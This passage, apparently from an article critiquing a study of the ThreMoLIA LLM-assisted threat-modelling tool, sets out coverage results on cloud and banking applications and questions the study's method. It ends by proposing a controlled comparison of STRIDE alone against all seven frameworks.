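|---|---|---|
| Cloud application | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Banking application | 58 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| AI flaws within the banking application | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Both applications | 65 of 70 (93%) | 39 of 70 (56%) |

The row for AI flaws is the best evidence that extra frameworks help, since STRIDE long predates LLMs. But the banking application accounts for 23 of the additional flaws, and 13 of those are unrelated to AI. The LLM itself probably found some of them. ThreMoLIA's best result also combines two runs that used extra documentation. ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the 63 flaws when given only a data flow diagram of the application.

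The study didn't penalise false alarms either, so a tool that predicted every conceivable threat would have scored 100%. A flaw counted as covered if an expert judged that a predicted threat described it, but a tester would still have had to find the flaw in the running software.

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of using more frameworks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its own work and calls for comparative studies of defect rates and incidents. Adamov and colleagues already have most of what such a study needs. They could run ThreMoLIA with STRIDE alone and then with all seven frameworks, using the same model and documents, and give testers equal time to confirm the predictions from each run. The extra frameworks would be worth the added work if the longer list led to more confirmed flaws per hour.
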